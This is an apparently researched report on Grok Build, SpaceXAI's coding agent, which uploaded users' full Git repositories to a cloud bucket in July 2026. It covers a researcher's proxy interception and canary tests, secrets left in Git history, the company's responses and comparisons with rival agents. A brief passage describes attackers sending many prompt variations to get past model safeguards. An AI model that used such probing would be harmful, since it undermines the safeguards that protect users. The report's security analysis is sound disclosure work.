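# Grok Build's code uploads and Elon Musk's promise to delete the data

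## What happened in July 2026

Grok Build is a coding agent made by SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company. It uses a language model to read, write and run code on a developer's machine. In July 2026, the pseudonymous researcher cereblab showed in *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI* (2026) that Grok Build was sending users' whole code repositories to a Google Cloud storage bucket kept by the company. SpaceXAI disabled the uploads with a change on its own servers, and on 13 July Musk promised that the company would delete everything it had received up to then.

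In the dispute that followed, people repeatedly confused different acts. A model can read a file without anyone keeping a copy. A company can store a file without training a model on it, and can delete the file without giving the owner a way to verify the deletion. There is strong evidence about Grok Build on some of these points and little on others.

### Coding agents, repositories and buckets

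Developers run Grok Build from a terminal, a text window for typing commands, so press reports often call it a CLI (command-line interface). The developer types a request, and the agent picks the files it needs, opens and edits them, and runs the result. The company's own description, SpaceXAI's *Grok Build*, also lists web searches and long-running tasks. The language model normally runs on the company's servers, so a file's contents must be sent there before the model can work on them. Any cloud-based coding agent therefore sends some code off the developer's machine in ordinary use, and The Hacker News (2026) warned readers not to think of Grok Build or its rivals as "local only".

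A repository is a project folder in which the program Git tracks files and keeps their past versions. Each time a developer "commits", Git records the state of the tracked files, and these records make up the Git history. This lets developers return to any earlier recorded state of the project, but it also makes passwords hard to remove. If a programmer commits a settings file containing a database password in March, then deletes the password and commits again in April, anyone with a copy of the full history can still read it in the March version. Developers can tell Git to ignore certain files, and an ignored file that nobody ever committed stays out of the history.

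Besides passwords, The Hacker News lists proprietary code, internal web addresses and customer data among the things a repository may hold. For a software firm, the code may be the main trade secret. Credentials are a more immediate danger, because an API key (a string of characters that identifies one program to another) often works for whoever has it. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that a member of the technical staff at SpaceXAI, then called xAI, had exposed such a key in a repository on the code-hosting site GitHub, and that the key gave access to several unreleased Grok models. That case resembles Grok Build's only in what the repositories contained, because outsiders could see the key, whereas Grok Build's uploads went to storage the company controlled.

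A bucket is a named container for files in a cloud storage service. The account holder decides who may open the files and how long they stay. Traffic between an agent and its model is different, because a provider can in principle process it and then discard it. Keeping data after answering the request it was sent for is called retention.

### The company and its product

The company changed its name twice in 2026, and reports use more than one of the names. Musk founded it as xAI, and SpaceX, his rocket company, acquired it in February 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported. The business kept trading under the old name at first, and xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026), in force from 10 April, identify the contracting company as X.AI LLC. On 6 May Musk wrote that xAI would be dissolved as a separate company and would "just be SpaceXAI, the AI products from SpaceX", according to Xinhua's *Musk says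 xAI to no longer operate as separate company* (2026). The rebranding on X followed on 6 July, Gizmodo (2026) reported.

That was less than a week before the uploads came to light, which probably explains why The Hacker News called the company xAI while other outlets called it SpaceXAI. The legal name has since changed again, to SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, according to SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), last updated on 27 October. All these names refer to the same line of business and the same Grok products.

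Grok Build was xAI's first coding agent. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Unveils First Coding Agent in Bid to Rival Anthropic* (2026) reported its launch on 14 May and described it as an attempt to catch up with Anthropic's Claude in a lucrative market. The product was in early testing. Engadget's *xAI introduces its coding agent called Grok Build* reported that only subscribers to the $300-a-month SuperGrok Heavy plan could use it at first.

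Access became much easier on 8 July, when the company released Grok 4.5 and made it the default model in Grok Build. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026) offered free use of it there for a limited time, though not yet in the European Union. In the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter issue *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*, Gergely judged the model close to its leading competitors at coding and 60 to 70% cheaper. Many developers tried it through Grok Build, and some noticed the uploads.

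### The order of events

- 10 to 12 July (Friday to Sunday): cereblab published the analysis. Accounts differ on the day.
- 12 July (Sunday): SpaceXAI stopped keeping users' code by default, according to its own later statement.
- 13 July (Monday): Outside tests found that the uploads had stopped. SpaceXAI made its first statement, and Musk promised the deletion.
- 14 July (Tuesday): Musk committed the company to publishing Grok Build's source code.
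- 15 July (Wednesday): SpaceXAI released the source code, with a longer statement about retention.

Sources disagree on when cereblab published. Hyrax's *Grok Build CLI Uploaded Your Entire Git Repo to xAI* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, gives the earliest date, 10 July. The Stack's *Grok Build uploaded entire code bases to SpaceXAI without telling users* gives Saturday 11 July, and TNW's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud* gives Sunday 12 July. The Register, a technology news site, also gave the Sunday in a report that Slashdot's *'Grok Build' Coding Tool Open Sourced This Week* quotes at length.

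Sources may disagree about the date partly because reporters saw different versions of the document. It is a gist, a GitHub page that its owner can keep editing, and cereblab retracted one early conclusion and later added a test that closed a gap in the evidence. The weekend of 11 and 12 July has the best support. Only Hyrax names the Friday before. Some coverage names the Monday after, but that looks too late because SpaceXAI later described its change of 12 July as a response to users' feedback.

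The write-up went viral among developers, and other users began checking their own machines. Two of them told The Stack that their logs appeared to show private repositories being uploaded without their knowledge. Another confirmed the finding on a second computer in a comment under the gist on 13 July.

By then the uploads had stopped. SpaceXAI had changed a server-side flag, a setting on its servers that alters how an installed program behaves, so no update was needed. The Hacker News reported that cereblab repeated the test on the Monday with the same installed version and saw no uploads, and that the developer Peter Dedene found the same setting on his own account. These tests show that the flag had changed by 13 July, but not exactly when. CBINEWS's *Grok Build被曝上传完整代码仓库至云端，xAI紧急修复但隐私争议未消* (2026), a Chinese trade report, places cereblab's confirmation some hours after the company's first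 public statement.

SpaceXAI made its first statement on X, also on the Monday. Its main assurance was that it never kept code from customers with zero data retention (ZDR), an arrangement under which the provider keeps no code or session records after answering. It pointed everyone else to a privacy command inside Grok Build. Two members of the technical staff, Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg, repeated the assurances to angry developers, according to CBINEWS.

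Musk then replied to Milich, promising to delete all user data uploaded before that point. In a separate post, he asked users to keep allowing some data retention because it helped with debugging. The first post concerned past data and the second future data, so they do not strictly contradict each other. The posts did little to calm people who had just learned that the company held their whole repositories.

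The source release came out of a second exchange on X. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, posted about the affair and hinted at an advantage of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, whose client code was already public. Musk answered within hours that SpaceXAI would publish Grok Build's code too. The company did so on 15 July under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone reuse and modify the code (Willison 2026). Observers made two guesses about the motive, and both may be right. Gergely thought that Altman's remark had influenced Musk, and the programmer Simon Willison presumed that the company wanted to regain its users' trust.

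SpaceXAI gave its fullest account of its conduct when it released the code. It acknowledged that during the early beta it had retained data by default for everyone without zero data retention (ZDR), which CyberInsider treated as the day's main news. The company said that users had always been able to turn the upload off and that it had respected their choice.

### Who established what

By intercepting the traffic of Grok Build version 0.2.93, cereblab recovered a complete repository with its history, including a file that the prompt had told the agent not to open. The Register reported the findings. Stevie Bonifield then relayed The Register's report in The Verge article *SpaceXAI’s Grok programming tool was uploading its users’ entire codebase*, which credits both cereblab and The Register.

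Small details changed in the news coverage. The Verge dates the findings to Monday, a day later than The Register's follow-up does. It also describes Grok Build as involving far more "data retention" than tools such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. But cereblab had compared the data each tool sent, and intercepted traffic cannot show how long each company kept it.

Most of the other coverage rests on the same captures, so the number of articles adds little to the strength of the evidence. CyberInsider credits a second source, the Chinese technology publication BlueDot News, alongside the security researchers. More useful support came from users who checked their own logs and from the company itself. Musk's promise to delete uploaded data implies that data had been uploaded, and SpaceXAI conceded in its 15 July statement that it retained data by default. After that, the uploads were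 not seriously disputed.

### What remained unknown

Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026), published on 14 July, listed what was still unclear after the company's answers: how many users the uploads had affected, which versions of Grok Build had sent repositories, how long SpaceXAI had stored the data, whether anyone had accessed it, and how customers could verify the deletion themselves.

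The 15 July statement gave a limited indication of how long copies were stored. If retention was on by default from the public launch on 14 May until 12 July, the oldest copies could have been about two months old when Musk made his promise, though this is only an inference from the two dates. The statement referred to retention in general, so it did not establish when Grok Build began uploading whole repositories or which version introduced the uploads.

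SpaceXAI did not give the number of users. It was presumably small while access cost $300 a month and grew quickly after the free offer of 8 July. If so, many of the people affected had been using the tool for less than a week. That would limit how much of their later work the company received, but one session was enough to send a repository with years of history.

The Hacker News also asked why Grok Build uploaded full repositories by default, a question missing from Axios's list. As of 15 July, Willison had not seen an official explanation. Musk's remark about debugging came closest to one. Gergely also suspected that a few engineers had wanted to make debugging easier, but objected that Git history and files of passwords are no use for that.

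## What the network captures showed

Most of what outsiders know about the uploads comes from traffic that cereblab recorded on a single Mac in July 2026. The recordings are strong evidence because they include the uploaded data itself. In two cases the researcher rebuilt a whole repository from one recorded request. But the recordings cover only one version of Grok Build and a few accounts and projects.

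### How the researcher recorded the traffic

Grok Build encrypts what it sends. Someone watching the connection could see which server the program contacted and how much data went there, but could not read the contents. cereblab therefore used an intercepting proxy, a program that stands between an application and the internet and relays messages both ways. The procedure had four steps:

1. The researcher installed mitmproxy, a free intercepting proxy, which generates its own certificate (the credential with which a server proves its identity).
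2. The researcher set the Mac to trust that certificate. The proxy could then stand in for the company's server, decrypt each message from Grok Build, record it and pass it on to the real server.
3. The researcher ran Grok Build with its traffic routed through the proxy. A script logged the destination, size and response code of every request, and saved the contents of requests to the company's servers.
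4. During the runs, the researcher also copied archives out of Grok Build's upload queue, a folder on the Mac where the program placed files it was preparing to send.

Grok Build accepted the proxy's certificate. Some programs block this kind of interception through certificate pinning, which means they accept only certificates that their makers chose in advance.

The tests used version 0.2.93 with an ordinary consumer login. cereblab published the program's SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the file changes, so that others could check whether they had the same program. The researcher also published hashes of the recordings, which show whether anyone has altered a recording since then but cannot prove how it was made.

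The first test repository was a throwaway. Each file held a canary, a unique marker that let the researcher identify the file if the marker appeared in a recorded request. One file held a fake API key and database password.

In the key runs, cereblab told Grok Build to reply "OK" and not to read any files. If the agent obeyed, it would have no reason to send file contents to the language model, so any file contents in the traffic would have left the machine by some other route.

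The network captures showed Grok Build sending data by two routes. Prompts and opened files went to the language model through an address ending in /v1/responses (the model channel). Copies of repositories and session records went to an address ending in /v1/storage (the storage channel).

### Files the agent opened

Programmers often keep a project's passwords and keys in a file named .env. cereblab let Grok Build read a .env file containing two fake passwords and found both, exactly as written, in a 48,070-byte request on the model channel. The model traffic also contained the markers from the other files the agent had read.

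Any cloud-based coding agent has to send some file contents to a server. The researcher objected that Grok Build had not blanked out the passwords in the file before sending it. The published instructions for repeating the test use the prompt "read every file", so the result does not show how often the agent would open a .env file during ordinary work.

The fake passwords were also readable phrases, unlike the long random strings that real services issue. cereblab acknowledged that Grok Build might have had a filter for keys in a recognisable format. The test shows that the file's name did not stop Grok Build from sending it, and that Grok Build did not remove these particular values.

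Gergely criticised the company for sending .env files "unencrypted". That is misleading as a description of the transfer, because the connection was encrypted and the researcher needed the proxy to read it. But the company's server did receive the passwords in readable form, and the captures cannot show whether the company encrypted them for storage.

Grok Build also packed the same fake passwords into a "session_state" archive, a record of the session, and put the archive in the upload queue. cereblab copied it from the queue, unpacked it and found the passwords. According to the researcher, the server accepted the archive through the storage channel.

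The evidence that such archives reached the company is less direct, because the archive came from a folder on the Mac and the surviving log of accepted storage requests came from a different session. The archives probably did reach the company, since they were queued for a channel that accepted every upload in that log. The recordings of whole repositories do not depend on this inference.

### The repository that Grok Build sent anyway

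cereblab first ran a control test on the model channel. The repository contained a file that the prompt had told the agent not to open, and that file's marker appeared in none of the recorded model requests. On this evidence the agent had followed the instruction.

The storage channel was harder to examine. Large amounts of data were leaving through it, but the researcher could not unpack the pieces to see which files they contained. A run on one of the researcher's own codebases then produced a manifest, a list of files that Grok Build had prepared for upload. It included a planted file that nobody had asked the agent to open, and the file's address in the company's storage bucket. The account reached its usage limit before the contents were uploaded, so the manifest showed only what the program had prepared to send.

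cereblab ran the decisive test after upgrading to a paid SuperGrok account. The researcher planted a new marker in a file called never_read_canary.txt and gave the prompt "Reply with exactly: OK. Do not read or open any files." Grok Build then sent a request of 152,102 bytes through the storage channel. The server returned code 200, the standard web response for a successful request.

The body of that request was a Git bundle, a single file that packs a repository's tracked files and history. Git's ordinary "clone" command can rebuild a repository from a bundle. When cereblab ran it on the recorded file, it produced a working repository with 47 files and four commits. The repository included the file that the agent had been told not to open, with its marker intact.

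Elsewhere, the write-up lists 298 files for the same codebase and does not explain the difference. Files that Git was not tracking could account for it, because a Git bundle leaves them out. If so, the bundle held the whole Git repository but only some of the files in the folder.

A second, unrelated codebase gave the same result. The researcher recovered a different marker from its bundle, which was smaller, at 31,743 bytes. Something specific to the first project is therefore unlikely to have caused the upload.

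*Grok Build CLI Repository Uploads, What the Wire Capture Proved*, an analysis by the security vendor Penligent, explains why this test rules out more innocent explanations. Neither a list of file names nor a set of hashes would have contained the marker. A temporary copy on the developer's disk would not have appeared in a network request that the server accepted. The model also could not have requested the file as context for its answer, because the marker was missing from the model channel.

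The recorded requests went to the company's own server, so the proxy could not record where the server sent the data next. cereblab identified the final destination from other evidence. The program contained the bucket's name, grok-code-session-traces, and the text "Uploading bytes to GCS via proxy" (GCS is Google Cloud Storage), and the manifest gave addresses in the same bucket. This evidence makes the identification convincing, though it does not show how long any particular bundle stayed in the bucket.

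### The 12 GB test

The bundle was only 152,102 bytes, and the server might have refused a much larger one. cereblab had already tested for a size limit with repositories of increasing size, filled with random data. Random data hardly compresses, so the size of an upload roughly indicates how much file content it carries.

| Repository | What the researcher saw on the storage channel | Log preserved |
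|---|---|---|
| 64 MB | One request of about 50.5 MB | No |
| About 600 MB | Dozens of chunks of about 7.5 MB | No |
| About 3 GB | Parts of 50 MB, sent directly to Google's storage servers | No |
| About 12 GB | 73 chunks of about 75 MB before the researcher stopped recording | Yes |

The researcher lost the logs of the three smaller runs, so only the written description of them remains. It reports that the 64 MB repository produced an upload about a fifth smaller than the repository itself, which is odd because the contents should not have shrunk. It is plausible that uploads grew with repository size, but a record survives only for the run in the last row.

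In that record, the 73 large chunks total 5,476,083,317 bytes, an average of 75,014,840 bytes each. The total is 5.48 gigabytes in decimal units, or 5.10 gibibytes (GiB) in the binary units that programmers often use. In the same session, the model channel carried 196,705 bytes in five requests.

The first total divided by the second is about 27,839, which cereblab rounds to 27,800. This ratio is more accurate than the figure of about 26,000 that Axios reported for the same test, because it uses the exact byte counts. Axios used rounded figures of 5.1 gigabytes and 192 kilobytes, which are binary amounts labeled with decimal units, and 5,100,000 divided by 192 is about 26,560.

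Axios also described the 192 kilobytes as the amount the coding task required, but the log shows only what Grok Build sent to the model. The session was hardly a normal coding task, because the free account ran out of its allowance and the server refused four of the five model requests. Apparently only one received an answer.

The ratio is a poor guide to ordinary use because cereblab had built a huge repository and barely used the model, which pushed the ratio up. A developer who worked all day on a small project might have sent more through the model channel than through the storage channel. The two recorded bundles were no larger than a few model requests.

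The ratio does show that more than five gigabytes left the machine without the model receiving the files, since 192 kilobytes cannot hold five gigabytes of random data. This is true even if the agent was asked to read the files, which is possible because the researcher did not save the prompt from this session.

cereblab stopped recording while chunks were still going out. The test therefore shows that the server accepted at least 5.10 GiB, and it does not show that a full 12 GB upload would have finished. There was also a limit of another kind: the company's settings capped any single file at 1 GiB.

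### Why the upload was not disobedience

The captures suggest that the model did not open the files it was told not to open, although Grok Build uploaded them. News reports accurately said that Grok Build had uploaded files it "was told not to open", a phrase that The Verge quoted from The Register, but readers could easily take this to mean that the model ignored the instruction.

In a coding agent, a language model selects each action, such as opening a file or running a command, and a program on the developer's machine carries it out. The program also runs some code that the model doesn't trigger. A prompt is an instruction to the model, so it has no effect on that code.

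The upload code was part of Grok Build itself. In the program file, cereblab found the names of components for collecting data, queueing it and sending it to Google Cloud Storage, along with status messages such as "collecting workspace files". After SpaceXAI released the source code, Willison (2026) reported in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* that it contained remnants of the same upload code, apparently disabled.

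The 12 GB session also indicates that the model was not choosing which files to send. The server began refusing model requests partway through, yet 76 of the 83 successful storage requests came at or after the first "too many requests" refusal, when the model was no longer answering.

A developer who told the agent to avoid a file, either in a prompt or in a standing instruction file, could at best keep that file out of the model channel. The instruction had no effect on the bundle. The uploads resulted from how the company had built and configured its program, so they are poor evidence about whether language models follow instructions.

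### Ignored, deleted and purged files

The recordings support the claim that Grok Build uploaded tracked files and their history. Gergely made a broader claim, writing that it had uploaded "every last file it could find in your local folder". If a developer's password was only ever in untracked files, the company may not have received it.

Developers commonly tell Git to ignore a .env file from the start and never commit it. Git then has no stored copy of the file, so an ordinary bundle cannot contain it. The Hacker News told readers that these files had stayed out of the bundle, a conclusion based on how Git works. cereblab tested only a tracked .env file and made no claim about ignored ones.

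A file that was not in the bundle may still have left the machine. If the agent opened an ignored file during a task, the file's contents presumably went to the model, as with any other opened file, and perhaps into the session archive too. Grok Build also prepared compressed archives of the codebase, separate from the bundle, and the researcher could not unpack the large codebase chunks sent through the storage channel. It is unknown whether any of these included ignored files.

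Git also keeps tracking a committed file if the developer later adds it to the ignore list, so a developer who relied on the list would have to check whether the file had ever been committed.

A password that someone committed and later deleted is a clearer case, since it stays in the Git history, which the bundles included. Penligent published a demonstration that commits a fake credential to a toy repository, deletes it in the next commit, then makes a bundle and clones it. The credential is readable in the recovered history, while an ignored file that was never committed is absent. The demonstration tests only Git, not Grok Build, but it shows what anyone holding a full bundle could recover.

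Developers can also purge a password by rewriting the history so that no remaining commit contains it. A bundle made after a thorough purge should not include the password, because a bundle packs only commits that a branch, tag or similar reference still leads to. But a purge can easily miss an old branch or tag that still leads to the original commit, and the password can then go into the bundle.

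A developer who purged a password from a repository's history in July could not remove it from a bundle that Grok Build had sent in June. As Penligent points out, rewriting the history does not change copies that already exist elsewhere.

The coverage blurred these cases. The Verge quoted The Register as saying that the uploads included "secrets deleted from history". Taken literally, that means passwords purged from the history, which no published test recovered from an upload. The finding instead supports the claim that the uploads could include secrets deleted from the current files but still present in the history.

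### Two conclusions the researcher withdrew

cereblab made two mistakes along the way, in opposite directions, and disclosed both. An early draft treated the emptying of the upload queue as proof that the files had been sent. The queue also empties when the program gives up and discards them, so this proved nothing, and the researcher withdrew the argument.

The other mistake led to the conclusion that large uploads were failing and that Grok Build was deleting the files locally. cereblab had measured the network traffic of a single process, one running part of the program, and found less than a megabyte. The measurement missed the traffic of a separate process that handled the uploads, as well as some data that went straight to Google's servers rather than through the company's.

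Neither error affects the final result, which is based on the contents and response codes of recorded requests. But the errors show how easily indirect evidence misleads in this case, which matters for the reports from other users because most relied on log files on their own machines.

### The home directory in the logs

The most detailed of those reports came from a user called wetlink, who commented under cereblab's write-up on 13 July. Wetlink had the same version of Grok Build, with an identical hash, on another Mac and had examined the program's local log. It contained 339 entries for "enqueued" repository uploads, across four repositories. In one session, the folder listed as the repository was the user's entire home directory, which usually holds all of a person's own files.

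Grok Build archived the codebase before and after each turn of the conversation, so 339 entries would correspond to about 170 turns. They do not represent 339 different repositories. The entries suggest that the program routinely prepared copies during normal work, which a laboratory test with planted files could not show.

"Enqueued" means that the program had placed an archive in line for upload, not that the archive left the machine or that the server accepted it. For this reason, cereblab had abandoned the queue as evidence. Some of wetlink's archives very probably arrived, given how reliably the server had accepted uploads in the recorded tests, but the log does not record which ones.

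Wetlink later corrected a mistake in the comment about which configuration settings worked. The correction left the count of 339 unchanged.

Willison's post quotes a user who reported running Grok Build in a home directory and seeing it upload SSH keys (files that allow logins to other computers), a password manager's database, documents, photos and videos. The post does not say how the user established this. The account may describe the same incident as wetlink's log.

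Three findings lend the report some support. The program's log confirms that Grok Build could treat a home directory as a repository. The 12 GB test showed that a folder's large size would not by itself have stopped an upload. cereblab also found that the queue could grow to tens of gigabytes and fill the disk, so the program would evidently copy a great deal of data.

There are also reasons to doubt the user's word "everything". A Git bundle can only be made from a repository, and a home directory is not normally one. The upload would have needed another format, such as the compressed archives named in wetlink's log. All of cereblab's published tests used repositories, so they did not cover this case. The limit of 1 GiB per file should also have excluded long videos, though a password database is usually small enough to fit under it.

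On this evidence, Grok Build prepared at least one upload that it associated with a home directory, and it may well have sent much of the contents. Anyone who ran the program from a home directory would be prudent to assume that the company received the keys stored there, though this is unproven because nobody has published a recording of such an upload.

Two users told The Stack that private repositories appeared in their logs, but those entries may also have recorded only queued files. In that case, they support the claim that Grok Build attempted uploads on many machines but do not independently prove that the data arrived.

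### What a recording on the user's machine cannot show

All the recorded repository bundles come from one researcher, cereblab, who published instructions and code for repeating the test. Outsiders had little time to use them because SpaceXAI switched the uploads off within days. The company's own statements partly make up for the lack of captures by other people.

The results also do not show that every user was affected. The 12 GB run used a free account, and the bundle tests used a paid one with the "Improve the model" setting turned off. cereblab acknowledged that it did not test every type of account or configuration.

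Many developers were most worried that SpaceXAI had trained its models on their code. cereblab said the tests did not prove this. Training would happen on the company's computers, after the data had passed the proxy, so the traffic would look the same whether the company trained on a bundle or never opened it.

The captures also cannot show whether employees read the code, and The Hacker News noted that the analysis did not claim any had. Opening a repository in the bucket would leave no trace on the developer's machine. Any record of it would be in the company's access logs.

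## Whether the uploads went beyond what coding agents need

Grok Build copied whole repositories by default, including files that no task had touched. SpaceXAI never published a full defence of the uploads. A sympathetic observer could argue that a cloud-based agent must send code to its model, that stored sessions help engineers find faults, and that people who try an early beta can expect its maker to collect more data than usual. These claims are all at least partly true, but they don't explain why the uploads went beyond the files used in a task.

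Musk made the debugging claim himself on 13 July. In a post that Gergely reproduces, he wrote that it was "actually helpful for debugging issues if we can retain some amount of data" and that the company always respected users' privacy settings. SpaceXAI mentioned the early beta two days later, when it acknowledged the default retention. In these statements, neither Musk nor SpaceXAI explained why Grok Build took entire repositories instead of some smaller amount. No official explanation appears to have come out by early December 2026.

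### What a coding task requires

A cloud agent has to send its model some code, as cereblab conceded, but a task rarely requires a whole repository. Suppose a developer asks for a fix to a login error. The agent searches the project for the error message, opens three files, edits one and runs the tests. The model needs the search results, the three files and the test output. To find when the error first appeared, the agent can run Git on the developer's machine and send the model the few relevant lines of history.

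Grok Build had the tools to work this way. In the source code that SpaceXAI released, Willison found tools for listing folders, searching text and reading files, some adapted from the coding agents Codex and OpenCode. SpaceXAI released that code after version 0.2.93, so that version may have had different tools. But the network captures show version 0.2.93 opening individual files and sending them to the model, as an agent with such tools would.

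The upload most clearly exceeded what the task needed when cereblab asked only for the reply "OK". The task required no project files, but the company received the whole repository. In the 12 GB test, the storage channel carried about 27,800 times as much data as the model channel.

SpaceXAI kept offering Grok Build after turning the uploads off, and on 15 July it told users they could run the published program with a model of their own. This also suggests that the program did not need the company's storage to answer requests.

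Some features do require a full copy of the repository. Cursor, a rival tool that SpaceX has since acquired, has "Cloud Agents" that work on a repository on virtual machines in the cloud. According to its *Privacy and Data Governance* documentation, Cursor stores an encrypted copy while an agent runs and deletes it afterwards. Grok Build instead edited files on the developer's own machine. Its engineers may have been preparing a similar feature, such as a way to resume a session on another computer, and the server settings that cereblab recorded included a "session registry". But SpaceXAI never gave this as a reason for the uploads, and nothing published connects the registry with the repository copies.

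### How Cursor searches code without storing it

Large projects are harder to search because an agent may not know which words to look for. A developer might ask where a program checks subscriptions when the code calls them "entitlements". A company could argue that it needs the whole codebase on its servers to answer questions like this.

Cursor's answer is an index made of embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a passage, so that passages about similar things get similar numbers. Cursor describes most of the procedure in its documentation, and Willison (2025) quotes an earlier account from the company that fills in the last step:

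1. When a developer opens a project, Cursor sends the code to its servers, computes the embeddings there and discards the code.
2. Cursor stores the embeddings together with disguised file paths and line numbers.
3. When the developer asks a question, Cursor computes an embedding of the question and finds the stored embeddings closest to it. This search returns paths and line numbers.
4. The program on the developer's machine uses them to read the matching lines from the local files, and sends those lines to the server to answer the question.

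Gergely said that Cursor creates embeddings on the user's machine, and argued from this that nobody needs to upload source code to index it. Gergely found it baffling that Grok Build worked differently when SpaceX now owned both products. But according to Cursor's documentation, which is the better authority on this point, Cursor temporarily sends the code to its server.

The correction weakens the contrast a little. An intercepting proxy might well record Cursor sending much of a codebase too. The products differ in what each company keeps, and a recording made on the user's machine could not confirm that Cursor discards the code. In the earlier account, the promise not to keep raw code applied to Cursor's privacy mode, which about half of its users had turned on, according to Willison. The current documentation makes the promise for indexing in general.

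Embeddings also carry some risk. Cursor assures customers that nobody can turn them back into source code, but the description reminded Willison of a research paper called *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. Someone who stole the index might therefore learn a good deal about the code, but they would not have a working repository with its history, as Grok Build's uploads contained.

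SpaceX already owned a way to search large codebases without keeping them, so code search is a poor justification for the bucket. There is also no sign that SpaceXAI used the bucket for search.

### How far debugging explains the uploads

Gergely's claim that Git history and .env files are not "in any way" useful for debugging seems too strong. Some faults in a coding agent appear only in a particular project. The agent might mishandle an unusual folder structure or miss a file it should have opened. A session record shows an engineer what the agent did, but the engineer cannot rerun the request without the project. Git history could help if the agent had failed while merging two branches, and a wrong value in a .env file could explain why a command did not work.

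This is a good argument for keeping a copy when something has gone wrong, but Grok Build did not limit uploads to those cases. It uploaded a repository after a request for a two-letter reply, and wetlink's log showed archives queued before and after every turn. SpaceXAI could have asked developers to attach their project when they reported a fault. It could also have replaced passwords with placeholders, since an engineer rarely needs a customer's working key to reproduce an error.

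Grok Build may have had the information it needed to upload less. cereblab found that one of the program's data-collection components was named "file_access_tracker". If this component did what its name suggests, it recorded which files the agent had opened, and the program could have uploaded only those. Grok Build also sent events to Mixpanel, an analytics service, and to a separate address on grok.com. cereblab did not publish the contents of these events, but analytics services usually record what people do in a program, and those records can reveal many faults without any source code.

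Wes Eklund, an Amazon Web Services engineer whom Gergely quotes, told Musk that he was a "huge fan" and understood the need for some trace data, but objected that the company seemed to have collected entire repositories containing sensitive information. Musk's phrase "some amount of data" is hard to reconcile with that, and debugging alone explains collecting session records much better than it explains collecting repositories.

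### What else whole repositories could be good for

SpaceXAI has given no official reason for the uploads, so outsiders can only infer a purpose from the form of the data. A pair of archives from before and after a turn, together with the developer's request, records a task, its starting point and its result. That combination would suit at least three uses, but nobody outside the company has shown that SpaceXAI used the data for any of them.

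Engineers could have replayed sessions by restoring the project to its state before the request and running the request again with a repaired version of the program. This would explain why Grok Build collected files that the agent had never opened, because a second run might open them.

The company could also use the same material to test how well a new model performs. It could give the new model the old request and files, then compare its changes with the earlier model's or run the project's own tests on them. Private code is attractive for this because the solutions are unlikely to be in the public internet data used to train the model.

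The archives would also be useful for training. A request paired with the finished change is an example of programming work, and the archive from the start of the next turn might show whether the developer had kept the change. Git history would add examples by human programmers, since each commit records a change, usually with a short description. Gergely saw no good reason to upload the history but said it could help train a model. This usefulness makes training a plausible motive, but it is not evidence that training took place.

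During the 12 GB test, Grok Build sent the server a request that cereblab identified as a duplicate check, which lets a program avoid uploading files the server already has. The addresses in the bucket also contained "repo_changes_dedup", where "dedup" is apparently short for deduplication. Engineers would have little reason to build this for occasional fault reports. It makes more sense if they expected to store many versions of the same project and wanted to save space, though that would be useful for replay, evaluation and training alike.

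Convenience may explain part of the design. Git can pack an entire repository with one command, while selecting the relevant files takes thought and can leave out something an engineer later wants. This fits Gergely's guess that a few engineers wanted to make debugging easier. The paired archives and the duplicate check make it unlikely that the collection was a simple accident, but a team could have built all of it for debugging without asking whether users would accept it.

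### What beta users could expect

People who install an early version of a program generally expect faults, and many would expect the maker to gather extra information about those faults. xAI had also told users that it wanted to learn from the beta, and Çelebi (2026) reported in *xAI launches Grok Build coding agent for developers* that the company planned to use subscribers' feedback to improve the product.

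A request for feedback suggests comments, and perhaps records of failed sessions, but hardly a copy of every project. The beta argument is even weaker because xAI described Grok Build as a tool for "professional software engineering", according to Çelebi, and professional programmers often work on code that belongs to an employer or a client. A programmer may be willing to take risks with a beta but have no right to take them on a client's behalf.

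The free offer of 8 July also brought in people who mainly wanted to try Grok 4.5. They had less reason to think of themselves as testers than the subscribers who had paid for early access.

TNW quoted xAI as claiming in its marketing that "nothing from your codebase" went to its servers during a session. If xAI did say this, it would count more heavily against the company, because users could reasonably have expected the opposite of what happened. But TNW gave no source for the quotation, and the claim could not be true of any agent whose model runs in the cloud, so it may originally have referred to something narrower. Even without the quotation, the beta argument is weak, because people can't learn from a beta label what a program collects, and cereblab found no description of the uploads in the setup materials.

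### How rival tools behaved

SpaceXAI could have called the uploads common practice if other coding agents had also uploaded repositories. cereblab looked for repository bundles in the traffic of three competitors: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. According to The Hacker News, Claude Code and Codex sent none. Gemini CLI sent none in an idle test, but its run on a realistic task hit a usage quota before it finished.

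Grok Build had uploaded a repository when it had practically nothing to do, so the incomplete run could have revealed the same behaviour in Gemini even though the agent was idle. It would have missed an upload that began only once the agent had started real work.

*Grok Build Uploaded Repos on a No-Read Prompt* (October 2026), from the machine-run website The Stochastic Parrot, reported that the traffic from nine runs of the same three rivals contained no canaries or Git bundles. The runs used a single prompt on one machine with default settings.

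These results support the conclusion that Grok Build was unusual in July. They are too limited to support Gergely's sweeping statement that the major competitors had "never violated user trust this way", because a handful of runs can't cover every version, setting and account, and a tool could copy code in some format other than a Git bundle. Still, three competing products evidently worked as coding agents without the kind of upload that Grok Build made by default, so it is hard to argue that the uploads were necessary.

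### Rivals also keep data

A company whose coding agent uploads less data may still store what it receives. Axios discussed the Grok Build affair alongside a dispute over two of Anthropic's most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Under a policy that took effect on 9 June 2026, Anthropic kept customers' prompts to these models, and the models' outputs, for 30 days.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the model's safeguards. A system that checked each prompt alone and deleted it immediately could miss the pattern.

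The policy affected only organisations with zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic already kept inputs and outputs from its consumer plans, including Claude Code use. The two companies' practices therefore affected nearly opposite groups of customers. SpaceXAI said that it had never kept code from ZDR customers, while Anthropic required such customers to accept retention to use the new models.

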